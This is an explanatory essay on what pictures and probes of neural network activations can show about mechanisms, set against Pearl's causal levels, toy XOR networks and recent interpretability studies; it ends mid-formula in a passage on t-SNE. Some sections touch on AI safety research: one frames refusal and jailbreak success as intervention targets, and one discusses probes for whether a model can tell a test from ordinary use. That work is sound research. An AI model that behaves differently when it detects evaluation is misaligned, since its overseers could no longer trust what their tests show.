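# What pictures of a neural network's internal representations can and cannot show about how it works

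## How a picture of a network's internals is made

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training adjusts the weights, the multipliers inside each layer, until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, so a network may do its task well while its developers cannot explain how. Interpretability researchers try to explain it, and they often start with a picture of the numbers inside the trained network. Well-known examples are scatter plots in which the months of the year form a ring, maps of the world recovered from a language model, and artificial images that strongly excite a single unit.

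Such a picture shows an association, meaning that some internal quantity varies with something a person can name. A mechanism is more than an association. It consists of the internal variables and steps by which an input causes an output, and someone who knows it can predict what will happen when one of those variables changes. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, a review of the field, treat visualisation as a way to generate hypotheses, to be tested by intervention, which means setting a quantity inside the network from outside and observing what changes. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, take a similar view of two-dimensional plots across the sciences. They compare these plots to microscopes and telescopes, which are good at revealing what nobody thought to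 look for, and advise against basing any definitive claim on such a plot.

### Layers, activations and representations

A very small network is enough to fix the vocabulary. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and its task is to output 1 when they differ and 0 when they match (a function called XOR). A single layer of weights cannot do this. Two units in between can:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)  
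h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)  
output = h₁ − 2h₂

A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Here h₁ and h₂ form a hidden layer, meaning a layer between the input and the output. Their two activations make up a vector, which can be treated as a point in space. That point is the layer's representation of the input.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Representation (h₁, h₂) | Output |
|---|---|---|
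| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

Plotted on graph paper, the four inputs now occupy three points, and a straight line separates the point with output 1 from the other two. No straight line could separate the original inputs by output. *Breaking Through*, a textbook chapter on multi-layer networks, describes the hidden layer as a nonlinear change of coordinates that the network learns from data. With the three points coloured by output, the plot is already a map in the same sense as any other picture of representations.

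Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a vector for every token at every layer. In a transformer, the usual architecture, these vectors form a running total that starts as the token's initial vector. Each layer takes its input from this total and adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. Some recent models, such as the one in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), carry several of these streams side by side, but most interpretability methods still assume one, as Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue*.

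### From activations to a map

The residual stream of a large model can have thousands of dimensions, so mapping it takes several steps, each of which involves a choice. Two studies illustrate these choices. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) maps emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) maps the characters that three openly available models can play.

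Making a picture starts with choosing inputs. For the emotion map, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. Each story was labelled in advance with its emotion. The map therefore describes emotion as it appears in the model's own fiction, although the researchers got similar results from dialogues. Lu and colleagues had their models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as gamer and oracle, and used another language model to discard answers that did not express the role.

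The next step is to choose a layer and a position in the text, and this choice can determine whether the picture shows any structure. *Gaze Heads* (2026), a study of a model that takes both images and text, used 500 picture strips and six prompts, each asking about a different panel, which gave 3,000 vectors at each of 36 layers. Before layer 15, the vectors for the six prompts overlap. Between roughly layers 20 and 28, they separate into six clusters, ordered from panel 1 to panel 6, and after layer 30 they merge again.

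Researchers have no agreed rule for picking the layer. Sofroniew and colleagues mostly used one about two-thirds of the way through the model, and Lu and colleagues used the middle one. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) studied the "intermediate" blocks of the LLaMa model. They took these to be blocks 6 to 27, where the full set is numbered 0 to 31, and they concede that the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. They also list six places within each block where one can record activations.

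*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses the vector at the last token by default and the average over all tokens as a comparison. The emotion map averages from the 50th token of each story onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The choice of position affects what the numbers measure. When Sofroniew and colleagues measured emotion in short conversations, the reading at the colon just before the model's reply correlated at 0.87 with the reading over the reply, compared with 0.59 for the reading at the end of the user's message.

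Recording the activations is mechanical, but researchers usually process them before plotting. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged the activations over all stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions, so each dot on their map represents an emotion rather than a single text. They then removed the main directions of variation found in emotionally neutral transcripts, to filter out influences unrelated to emotion. Their main findings held without this step. In the models Ning and colleagues studied, the vector at the first position of a text is far longer than the others, and a few such outliers can hide the structure among the rest. Scaling every vector to the same length is one remedy, but it discards any information the lengths carried.

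Then the maker reduces thousands of dimensions to two. The oldest common method is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction w₁ along which the vectors x vary most, then the direction at right angles to it, w₂, along which they vary most. Each vector is plotted at the point (w₁·x, w₂·x). The two axes of the emotion map account for 26% and 15% of the variance, so the map omits the other 59%.

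t-SNE and UMAP arrange the points so that close neighbours in the full space stay close on paper, rather than looking for directions. De Bodt and colleagues warn that the distances between clusters may then mean nothing. UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly than t-SNE and so draws tighter clusters. Both methods have settings, such as how many neighbours to count. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) tried every value from 3 to 12 for each layer and kept the one that scored best on a measure of how faithfully the plot preserved neighbourhoods. That is a reasonable procedure, but readers see only the plots it selected.

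Colouring the dots affects which ones readers see as belonging together, though it doesn't change their positions. Sofroniew and colleagues coloured the emotions in their UMAP plot by group, using an algorithm that sorts points into however many groups the user requests. They tried several numbers and showed ten, which gave groups that made sense to them.

The last step is to name the axes and clusters. The emotion researchers found that their horizontal axis correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant an emotion is, and their vertical axis at 0.66 with ratings of its intensity, across the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of people. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 name the ten clusters. Lu and colleagues named their axes by hand after looking at which roles fell at either end. They were confident about the main axis, which runs from roles like *bard* and *ghost* to roles like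 *reviewer* and *consultant* and is nearly the same in all three models. They labelled some of the lesser axes with a question mark, e.g. "Empathetic ↔ Blunt?".

The question marks are good practice because a name always covers more than the examples that suggested it. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023), the philosopher Tim Räz argues that where a person sees an airplane, an image network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and that we cannot tell which from the examples alone.

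A plausible name for a direction can fail on new inputs, as an experiment at Google DeepMind shows. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used yes/no questions with no preceding conversation to find a direction that cleanly separated true answers from false ones, so "factuality" seemed a fair name for it. But when they put a short exchange before the questions, in which a user announces that it is opposite day and the model gives a couple of reversed answers, the false answers fell on the "factual" side. The researchers suspect that the direction had tracked something closer to which answer the situation calls for, which in the original questions was also the true answer.

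### Other kinds of picture

Many pictures of a network show the output of a probe rather than a scatter plot. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a label from activations. If a probe can extract information from a layer, that information is decodable, whether or not the network uses it. In the XOR network, a probe could predict from (h₁, h₂) whether both inputs are 1, but it could not distinguish (0, 1) from (1, 0), because the network maps both to the same point.

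Researchers plot probe outputs as heat maps over words, layers or whole prompts. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with their emotion vectors, and one of their plots tracks the readings as a user reports taking larger and larger doses of Tylenol for back pain. The wording stays nearly constant while the danger grows, so the plot is better evidence that the vectors respond to meaning than a list of sad and happy sentences would be.

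Another technique produces an image that maximises one unit's activation. *Feature Visualization* (2017) popularised it. The researcher calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, changes the pixels to raise it, and repeats. Without constraints, this process tends to produce something like noise, so researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking images. Räz notes that these constraints can introduce features of their own.

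The last common kind of picture is a list of text snippets, used with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and typically fewer than 1% of features are active on any one input. To find out what a feature responds to, a researcher reads the texts that activate it most. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that activates on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which most readers would label as typos. A dictionary usually holds between 16,384 and 262,144 features, but people typically inspect only about a hundred, so language models write most of the labels and also grade them. Kim and colleagues describe this as a self-referential loop, with no independent correct answers to check against.

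### Changing the network

All of these pictures come from observing a network as it runs. Three other techniques interfere with the network, and the XOR network is small enough that you can try them on it by hand.

Ablation removes a unit, direction or component by setting it to zero or to its average value, to see how the output changes. When h₂ is set to zero, the output for (1, 1) rises from 0 to 2 and the other three outputs stay the same, so h₂ cancels the output when both inputs are on.

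Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to see which part of the output depends on them. If the network runs on (1, 1) with both hidden activations copied from the run on (0, 1), the output becomes 1, the answer for (0, 1). Copying only h₁ gives −1 and copying only h₂ gives 2, so the answer depends on the two units in combination.

Steering adds a direction to the activations to change the output. Adding (1, 0) to the hidden layer when the input is (0, 0) changes the output from 0 to 1. Lu and colleagues also steered the language models they studied. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end of their main axis made the models more likely to fully take on other characters.

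### Four questions between a picture and an explanation

A two-dimensional plot of a network's activations leaves out most of their directions, and methods like t-SNE and UMAP can distort what they keep. A cluster or gap in the plot may therefore not exist in the activations, so it needs checking against the full vectors.

Structure in the picture may come from the inputs rather than from what the network learned. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that a much simpler model, applied to their stories or even to the emotion words alone, might give a similar layout. Researchers can check this with a control, which means running the same analysis on something that lacks the supposed mechanism, such as an untrained network or a fixed table of word vectors.

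A map of a layer cannot show whether the network uses the information there, meaning whether changing that information would change the output. Suppose the last line of the XOR network read "output = h₂". The network would then compute AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and h₁ would have no effect on the output. Yet the hidden layer would still place the four inputs on the same three points. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal evidence, and a map belongs to the lowest, observation. Peng and colleagues encountered this problem in a language model with four parallel streams. By a standard measure of similarity, the streams looked much alike in many layers. But when the researchers zeroed streams 1 and 3 together, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the change in the model's predictions on average, while restoring stream 1 undid only 67%.

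The shape of the plot does not show which algorithm the XOR network uses. Adding the inputs would produce its three points, but so would a lookup table with four entries.

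## What observation, intervention and counterfactual evidence each support

Researchers can ask which things inside a network occur together, what would change if someone altered a part, or what would have happened in a particular run if something had been different. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three corresponding levels and gives each its own notation.

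### Pearl's three levels

The lowest level is association, written P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where one observes x. For example, one can use sales records to find out whether customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss.

Intervention comes next, and concerns P(y | do(x), z), the probability of y when someone sets X to x and then observes z. A shop cannot tell from its old sales records what doubling a price would do, because whatever led it to raise prices in the past may also have changed what customers bought.

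The highest level is the counterfactual, P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome was y′. Pearl's example is what Joe would earn had he finished college, given his actual salary and that he attended for only two years.

A model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those below it, but not those above. No quantity of sales data reveals the effect of an untried price, and a drug trial does not reveal how a patient who took the drug would have fared without it. Observations can support a conclusion about an intervention only with the help of assumptions about what causes what. Suppose a third variable Z is the only thing that affects both X and Y. Then

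P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

and everything on the right can come from observation. But the claim that Z is the only such variable comes from outside the data, and Pearl notes that in this simple case no data could confirm or refute it.

### The levels applied to a model's refusals

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use these levels to work out what interpretability experiments can establish. Their main example is a language model that refuses some requests. Let h be the representation at some layer, and y be 1 when the model refuses.

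| Level | Question | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does h predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it |
| Intervention | Does setting h to a chosen value change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
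| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak succeeded, what change to h would have made the model refuse? | On this run, that change would have caused a refusal | The same change would work on other prompts |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. In notation, the first row compares P(y | h) with P(y), and the second compares P(y | do(h = h̃)) with P(y), where h̃ is the value the researcher chose.

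Joshi and colleagues assign a method to a level by asking whether the researcher manipulated the system or only observed it. PCA plots and probes involve only observation, so they give evidence of association, even when they are described in causal terms. If a probe on layer 12 predicts the sentiment of a text with 92% accuracy, the result supports the conclusion that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12.

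Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as asserting more than the method established. They judged the strength of a claim largely by its verb, but some researchers who write that a layer "encodes" a property may mean only that a probe can decode it. The figure is therefore better evidence of how easily readers could be misled than of how many findings are wrong.

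### Why single runs need separate treatment

Counterfactual evidence is easier to get from a network than from a patient. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network is a deterministic function and that experiments on it are perfectly reproducible. A researcher can run the same prompt twice and change one unit the second time, whereas a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient.

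Joshi and colleagues nevertheless class most such experiments as interventions. They imagine a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have produced if layer 5 had held the activations it has for "The Colosseum is in". In Pearl's scheme, answering this question takes three steps: infer the background factors behind the actual run, change the variable, and recompute the outcome with those factors held fixed. They argue that activation patching carries out only the second step, because the other two need a model of how the variables depend on one another.

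This objection has little force for questions about exact activations, since the weights already are such a model, but it matters much more for questions about a concept. Many different activation vectors would fit the description "the Colosseum instead of the Eiffel Tower", and the researcher has to decide which other properties of the original prompt to keep.

Interventional and counterfactual evidence should also be kept apart because an average effect can hide effects on individual inputs. Suppose the four possible input pairs are equally common in the XOR network, which outputs 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 half the time whether x₁ is set to 0 or to 1, so the intervention has no effect on average. Yet changing x₁ alone changes the output for every input pair. A researcher who looked only at the overall average would conclude that x₁ does nothing, but splitting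 the results by x₂ would show its effect.

### What counts as a mechanism

In the literature on causality, a mechanism is a causal chain from a cause to an effect. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, recommend the same definition for neural networks. The network's own computation is already a complete causal graph from input to output, and any variable z on the way is a mediator. They measure how much a mediator matters by its indirect effect:

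IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here m is some measure of the output, such as the probability of a particular word, z₁ is the value of z when the network runs normally on input x, and z₂ is a value the researcher substitutes.

The complete graph of a large model is useless as an explanation because it consists of billions of multiplications. Researchers want a smaller graph, with variables a person can understand, that still correctly predicts the effects of interventions. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe the target as the system's functional organisation, meaning the organised activities of the components that matter to its behaviour. They recommend studying the system as biologists study organisms, by dividing it into parts, locating their functions and manipulating them experimentally.

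A proposed mechanism therefore has to predict the results of interventions as well as match the network's ordinary outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call matching the outputs behavioural faithfulness, and they also require the explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's. They contrast this with a purely statistical standard, on which X explains Y whenever P(Y | X) differs from P(Y), so shark attacks would help explain ice cream sales because the two are correlated.

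The same distinction applies to the word "represents". Ayonrinde and Jaburi, drawing on Harding's work, use the word in a stricter sense than usual. They say that activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the network uses that information in its task, and patching in activations from an input with the property can make the network mistake another input for one that has it. A map gives evidence only about the first condition.

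### A unit that predicts the output and does nothing

A network simpler than one that computes XOR shows that association and intervention can give very different results. It has two binary inputs, a and b. In the data, a is 1 half the time and b equals a in 95% of cases. The two hidden units copy the inputs, so h₁ = a and h₂ = b, and the output is y = h₁. Nothing connects h₂ to the output.

| a = h₁ | b = h₂ | Share of cases | y | y after do(h₂ = 1) |
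|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 47.5% | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 47.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.5% | 0 | 0 |

Among the cases where h₂ happens to be 1, the output is almost always 1 too:

P(y = 1 | h₂ = 1) = 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.025) = 0.95

Setting h₂ to 1 in every case leaves the output exactly as it was:

P(y = 1 | do(h₂ = 1)) = 0.475 + 0.025 = 0.5

On a map of the hidden layer coloured by y, the colour changes almost completely from one end of the h₂ axis to the other. A probe given h₂ alone would predict the output correctly 95% of the time. PCA doesn't identify the unit that matters either, because its first principal component, which accounts for 95% of the variance, gives h₁ and h₂ equal weight. Steering along that component would change the output, but only through h₁. This is one of several ways interventions can mislead.

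The data do contain a clue. In the 5% of cases where the two units disagree, y follows h₁ every time. Pearl's formula puts those cases to use. With a in the role of Z,

P(y = 1 | do(h₂ = 1)) = P(y = 1 | h₂ = 1, a = 0) × 0.5 + P(y = 1 | h₂ = 1, a = 1) × 0.5 = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5

which is the right answer, and nobody had to touch the network. But the calculation relies on knowing that a is the only source of the association, and on having cases where h₂ is 1 and a is 0.

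If b always equalled a, there would be no such cases and the formula would be undefined. The rules y = h₁, y = h₂ and y = ½h₁ + ½h₂ would then produce the same outputs on every input in the data, and the same maps under any colouring. They would still respond differently to an intervention. When both inputs are 1, setting h₂ to 0 gives an output of 1 under the first rule, 0 under the second and ½ under the third.

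### Why a map cannot settle how a layer is used

The argument behind this example applies to any layered network, and it has two premises. The first is that a layer's activations depend only on the input and on the layers up to that point. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the functions the successive layers compute, the representation at layer k is

h = f_k(… f₂(f₁(x)))

and no later layer appears in the expression. The positions of the points on a map of layer k therefore depend on the inputs, the first k layers and the plotting method.

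The second premise is that two networks can share their first k layers and differ above them. Developers routinely create such pairs by freezing a trained network's lower layers and training new upper layers for another task. One set of upper layers may use a property that the other does not.

Both networks therefore yield the same map of layer k, although only one uses the property, so the map cannot show which network a researcher is looking at. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about probes. A probe cannot distinguish two models if the same linear boundary separates their representations equally well, whether or not either model uses the concept. In their terms, decodability is identifiable from this evidence, because the evidence rules out every rival answer, but use is not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, goes further by excluding work based on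 probing alone from its definition of mechanistic interpretability.

Colouring the map by the network's output adds some information about the upper layers, as the 5% of mismatched cases did. This helps distinguish the rival networks only if they give different outputs on the plotted inputs.

A real network that counts objects shows the same gap between what a layer contains and what the network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image transformer to count squares and rectangles, which it learned to do without error. Such a network divides the picture into patches, keeps a vector for each patch, and bases its answer on one additional summary vector. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the vector of a single object's patch with over 90% accuracy. Huang and Chang then copied that patch's vector between runs on pictures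 with different numbers of objects. This did not change the answer in the final layers, but in the middle layers, where probes recovered the count poorly, it could change the answer from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1. A map of the patch vectors coloured by count would therefore probably look clearest in the final layers, where copying a patch's vector no longer affected the answer.

The network's design guarantees this result at the last layer, because no later step carries information from the patches to the summary vector. But the effect can fade earlier. In one test with four objects, it was gone by layer 9 in a network with layers numbered 0 to 11.

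### The objection that layers are trained together

Training adjusts all of a network's layers at once, changing the lower ones in whatever way improves the final output. One could therefore argue that if a layer holds a property that takes several steps to compute and can't be read from any single word or pixel, the network probably uses that property for something.

Training pressure is a good reason to think a network is more likely to use a property in some ways than in others. But it does not show which output the property affects or how, or whether the network uses the property itself or something that usually accompanies it. Some information in a layer is also there because it was carried over from the input, not because training favored it.

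A property can remain decodable from layers that training has devoted almost entirely to something else. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the speech model wav2vec2 to identify speakers. They could still decode speech sounds from its top layers with better than trivial accuracy, but information about those sounds accounted for almost none of the variation in the activations there. This does not prove that the model ignores speech sounds, because small variations can still affect its output.

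A probe can also pick up information the model uses together with information it doesn't use. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), researchers split a model's activations into sparse autoencoder features and ranked them separately by how closely they matched a probe and by how sensitive the output was to them. Ablating the features that ranked highly on both flipped the model's output substantially more often than ablating equally large sets of random features or of features that ranked highly only on their match to the probe. The probe had picked up some information the model used, but the researchers could not have identified which part from the probe's accuracy.

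### Rules from brain imaging

Neuroscientists faced the same problem earlier, since they record brain activity while a person sees or does something. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, worked out which causal conclusions such recordings allow. They define Xᵢ as a cause of Xⱼ if the distribution of Xⱼ under the intervention do(Xᵢ = x) depends on x.

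An encoding model predicts the recorded features from the experimental condition, P(X | C). A feature is relevant in encoding if, considered on its own, it varies with the condition. A decoding model, such as a probe, predicts the condition from the features, P(C | X). A feature is relevant in decoding if adding it to all the other features improves the prediction.

The conclusions also depend on whether the condition comes before or after the recorded activity. The experimenter can randomise a stimulus, which comes before the activity, but cannot externally set a response, which comes after it. For a neural network, the stimulus corresponds to a property of the input and the response to the output.

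| Relevant in encoding | Relevant in decoding | Condition is a stimulus | Condition is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not tested | Effect of the stimulus | Possible cause of the response |
| No | Not tested | Not an effect | Not a cause |
| Not tested | Yes or no | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Yes | Yes | Effect, direct or indirect | Possible cause |
| Yes | No | Indirect effect only | Not a direct cause |
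| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
| No | No | Neither an effect nor context | Neither a cause nor context |

The third row means that a decoding model, such as a probe, cannot show by itself whether a stimulus S affects a variable. Suppose S affects X₁, and an unrelated source of noise X₂ also affects X₁. X₂ then helps to decode S, because the decoder can use it to subtract the noise from X₁, although S has no effect on X₂. This is what "provides context" means in the table. Or suppose that S affects X₁, which affects X₂. X₂ is then an effect of S, but the decoder doesn't need it because it adds no information about S once X₁ is known.

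Encoding and decoding models are more informative together. In an EEG study, Weichwald and colleagues compared brain activity in 18 men when they were told to rest and when they were told to plan a reaching movement. An encoding model alone showed which rhythms responded to the instruction. Adding a decoding model provided evidence that rhythms over sensorimotor or visual areas responded directly, while those in higher areas such as the precuneus responded only through other brain activity. Here "directly" means without any recorded step in between, so there could still be an unrecorded one.

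The rules also classify h₂ correctly in the toy network, which shows that observation can sometimes rule out a use. h₂ varies with y, so it is a possible cause, but it adds no information about y once h₁ is known, so it is not a direct cause.

That verdict depends on an assumption called faithfulness, that variables are independent only where the causal structure makes them so. Neural networks can easily violate it. In the XOR network, x₁ is independent of the output when all input combinations are equally common, so anyone applying the rules would wrongly conclude that x₁ is not a cause. Duplicated units lead to a similar error. If b always equalled a in the toy network, neither hidden unit would give any information about the output beyond what the other gives, and anyone applying the rules would reject both as direct causes, including the one that produces the output.

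### What a map shows when the researcher controls the input

When a researcher randomises a property of the input and the activations vary with it, the property must be affecting the activations, because nothing inside the network could have influenced the random choice and no third factor could have influenced both. So a map can be evidence of an intervention's effect, provided the intervention was on the input and the claim is about the activations.

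The picture-strip study described earlier has nearly this form. Every strip came with the same six questions, so the clusters are an effect of the question and cannot come from differences between the strips.

The same map doesn't show whether the clusters affect the answer. A change to the input spreads through many units and usually changes the output too, so even a unit with no connection to the output can vary with it. In the toy network, if b were a copy of a, randomising a would make h₁, h₂ and y change together. The map would correctly show that a affects h₂, but it would look the same whether or not h₂ produced the output. To test whether h₂ affects the output, a researcher has to change h₂ itself while leaving a alone.

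Even the claim about the input covers only what the researcher varied. The stories used to make the emotion map covered the same topics for every emotion, so topic can't explain the layout. However, asking for a sad story changes the story's vocabulary as well as its mood. The design therefore supports the claim that the request affects the activations, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from individual words.

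### Why natural text weakens the first step

Researchers often take their inputs from existing text instead, where properties occur together and are not randomised, so a property can appear to affect the activations when it does not. In the toy network's data, P(h₂ = 1 | a = 1) is 0.95, so a map coloured by a suggests that a affects h₂. But if a researcher set a at random without changing b, the probability that h₂ = 1 would be 0.5 whatever the value of a.

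*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) identified a confound in research on whether language models can tell a test from ordinary use. Earlier studies had trained probes to separate benchmark questions from chat messages. Benchmark questions usually follow a rigid template, such as multiple choice, and chat messages do not, so purpose (test or ordinary use) varied together with format. Devbunova tested probes on all four combinations of purpose and format, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

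At layer 24, a probe trained in the usual way labelled 98.8% of benchmark questions as tests and none of the chat messages. When Devbunova had another model rewrite chat messages as benchmark items, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. It labelled none of the conversational test items as tests. Rewriting the chat messages in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template rather than to formal language.

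A second probe, trained on all four combinations, labelled only 7.2% of the rewritten chat messages as tests, and correctly labelled all the conversational test items as tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes this as recovering a genuine signal of context. That may overstate the result, because the conversational test items were all opening lines from a single dialogue dataset, which Devbunova calls an approximation, and were shorter than the other prompts. The probe may have learned in part to recognise that dataset.

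Another remedy is to edit natural sentences so that only one property changes. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, did this for grammatical gender in Spanish. Their program turns *el programador talentoso* ("the talented programmer", masculine) into *la programadora talentosa*, changing the noun and every word that has to agree with it. They then compared two estimates of how gender affects the activations h:

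Naive = average h over masculine sentences − average h over feminine sentences

Paired = average over all sentences of (h for the masculine version − h for the feminine version)

The naive estimate includes everything that tends to accompany gender in the corpus, such as which professions and topics appear with masculine nouns, while the paired estimate holds the rest of the sentence fixed. For the edited nouns in the language model BERT, the two estimates pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.80 for gender and 0.96 for singular versus plural (1 would mean the same direction). The naive estimate therefore had some value, but it varied more between corpora than the paired estimate did.

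Probes did worse. Those that predicted gender from a representation of the whole sentence scored above 90% on the original text but only about 60%, close to chance, once Amini and colleagues added the edited versions. Faulty edits may explain some of that drop, since a native speaker judged only 73 of 100 sampled edits correct. The method also cannot be used when a property never varies independently. *Puente* ("bridge") is always masculine, so no edit can change its gender while keeping the word, just as no data could separate h₁ from h₂ when b always equalled a.

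Researchers who cannot edit the inputs can still adjust for properties that occur together. For example, a word's grammatical category is closely linked to its identity, so an ordinary probe for grammar may be detecting particular words. Shen and colleagues reverse the usual probe by predicting the activations from many properties at once, then remove one property and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. In both BERT and wav2vec2, removing the grammatical properties made the prediction worse even when the probe still had information about the words, so grammar accounted for some of the variation that word information did not. The adjustment covers only the properties that the researchers included, and as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot establish causation or what role a property plays in the model's computation.

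## Whether the picture shows the structure that is in the activations

PCA plots mislead mostly by hiding structure. t-SNE and UMAP plots can also hide structure, and they can make groups of vectors look far more separate than they are.

### What PCA keeps and what it can hide

A PCA plot shows the two directions along which the vectors vary most and drops all the others. For any two vectors,

(full distance)² = (distance in the plot)² + (distance along the dropped directions)²

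Two groups that lie apart in a projection are at least that far apart in the activations, provided nobody has rescaled the axes. An overlap is much weaker evidence that the groups are close together, because they may differ along a direction that the projection leaves out.

A network can rely on a direction with very little variance. For example, a layer might have two independent units. The first has a standard deviation of 10 and no effect on the output. The second is +1 or −1, equally often, and determines the output. Their variances are 100 and 1, so the first principal component lies along the first unit and accounts for 99% of the variance. The next layer can still use the second unit by giving it a large weight.

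A plot of a trained network's activations can also miss a property that the network represents. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to compute two properties of a binary input, an easy linear one and a hard, highly nonlinear one. It computed both perfectly on new inputs, and its final step read both in the same way. In the layer before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. A plot of the top components shows clear clusters for the easy property and no obvious sign of the hard one.

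*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports experiments in which each extra easy property pushed the hard one back by one principal component. A two-dimensional plot of a network that computes dozens of properties could therefore easily miss the hard ones. This happens partly because networks tend to learn easy properties first. When the researchers trained the hard property first, the gap between the easy and hard properties narrowed.

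A language model gave a similar result. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of invented names, one set after another. A linear probe distinguished names in the first set from names in the last with about 90% accuracy, even for names it was not trained on, but the two groups overlap in a plot of the first two principal components.

The same researchers made another plot in which the averages of the six sets form a straight line in the order of training. They used the difference between the first and last averages as the horizontal axis, which guaranteed that those two would lie apart but did not force the other four into the right order. The line looks straight partly because of the projection they chose, since the averages do not lie on a line in the full space and another projection shows a slight curve. Hand-picked axes can reveal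 structure that PCA misses, but readers need to know how the researchers picked them.

Even a PCA plot that accounts for nearly all the variance may omit what the network needs. Salfati (2026) reports in *Variance Is Not Importance* that two of GPT-2's 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance after block 3. Keeping only the top eight dimensions in blocks 3 to 8 preserved about 95% of the variance but raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, from 47 to 3,441. With 256 dimensions and about 99.9% of the variance, perplexity was still 145. Errors accumulate from block to block, so altering a single block would probably do less damage.

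A component may also dominate because a few vectors are unusually long. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one component accounts for about 93% of the variance in some middle layers of the language model Pythia-160M, compared with 4% or 5% in untrained copies. After the model's final normalisation, which rescales each vector, the share is only 6%. Much of the 93% therefore probably comes from a few very long vectors, like those Ning and colleagues found at the first position of a text.

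PCA also requires its directions to be at right angles. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists this as a poor match for networks, whose features often correlate or partly overlap. A single principal component may therefore mix several features, and a label that fits only one of them will be misleading.

### How t-SNE arranges the points

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008, first works out which points are neighbours in the full space, then searches for a flat arrangement with similar neighbours.

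For each point xᵢ, the algorithm gives every other point xⱼ an affinity, which falls with distance along a bell curve of width σᵢ:

p(j | i) = exp(−‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖xₖ − xᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The denominator makes the affinities of each point sum to 1. The user controls the widths through a setting ρ, which is also called perplexity. The algorithm chooses each σᵢ so that

−Σⱼ p(j | i) log₂ p(j | i) = log₂ ρ

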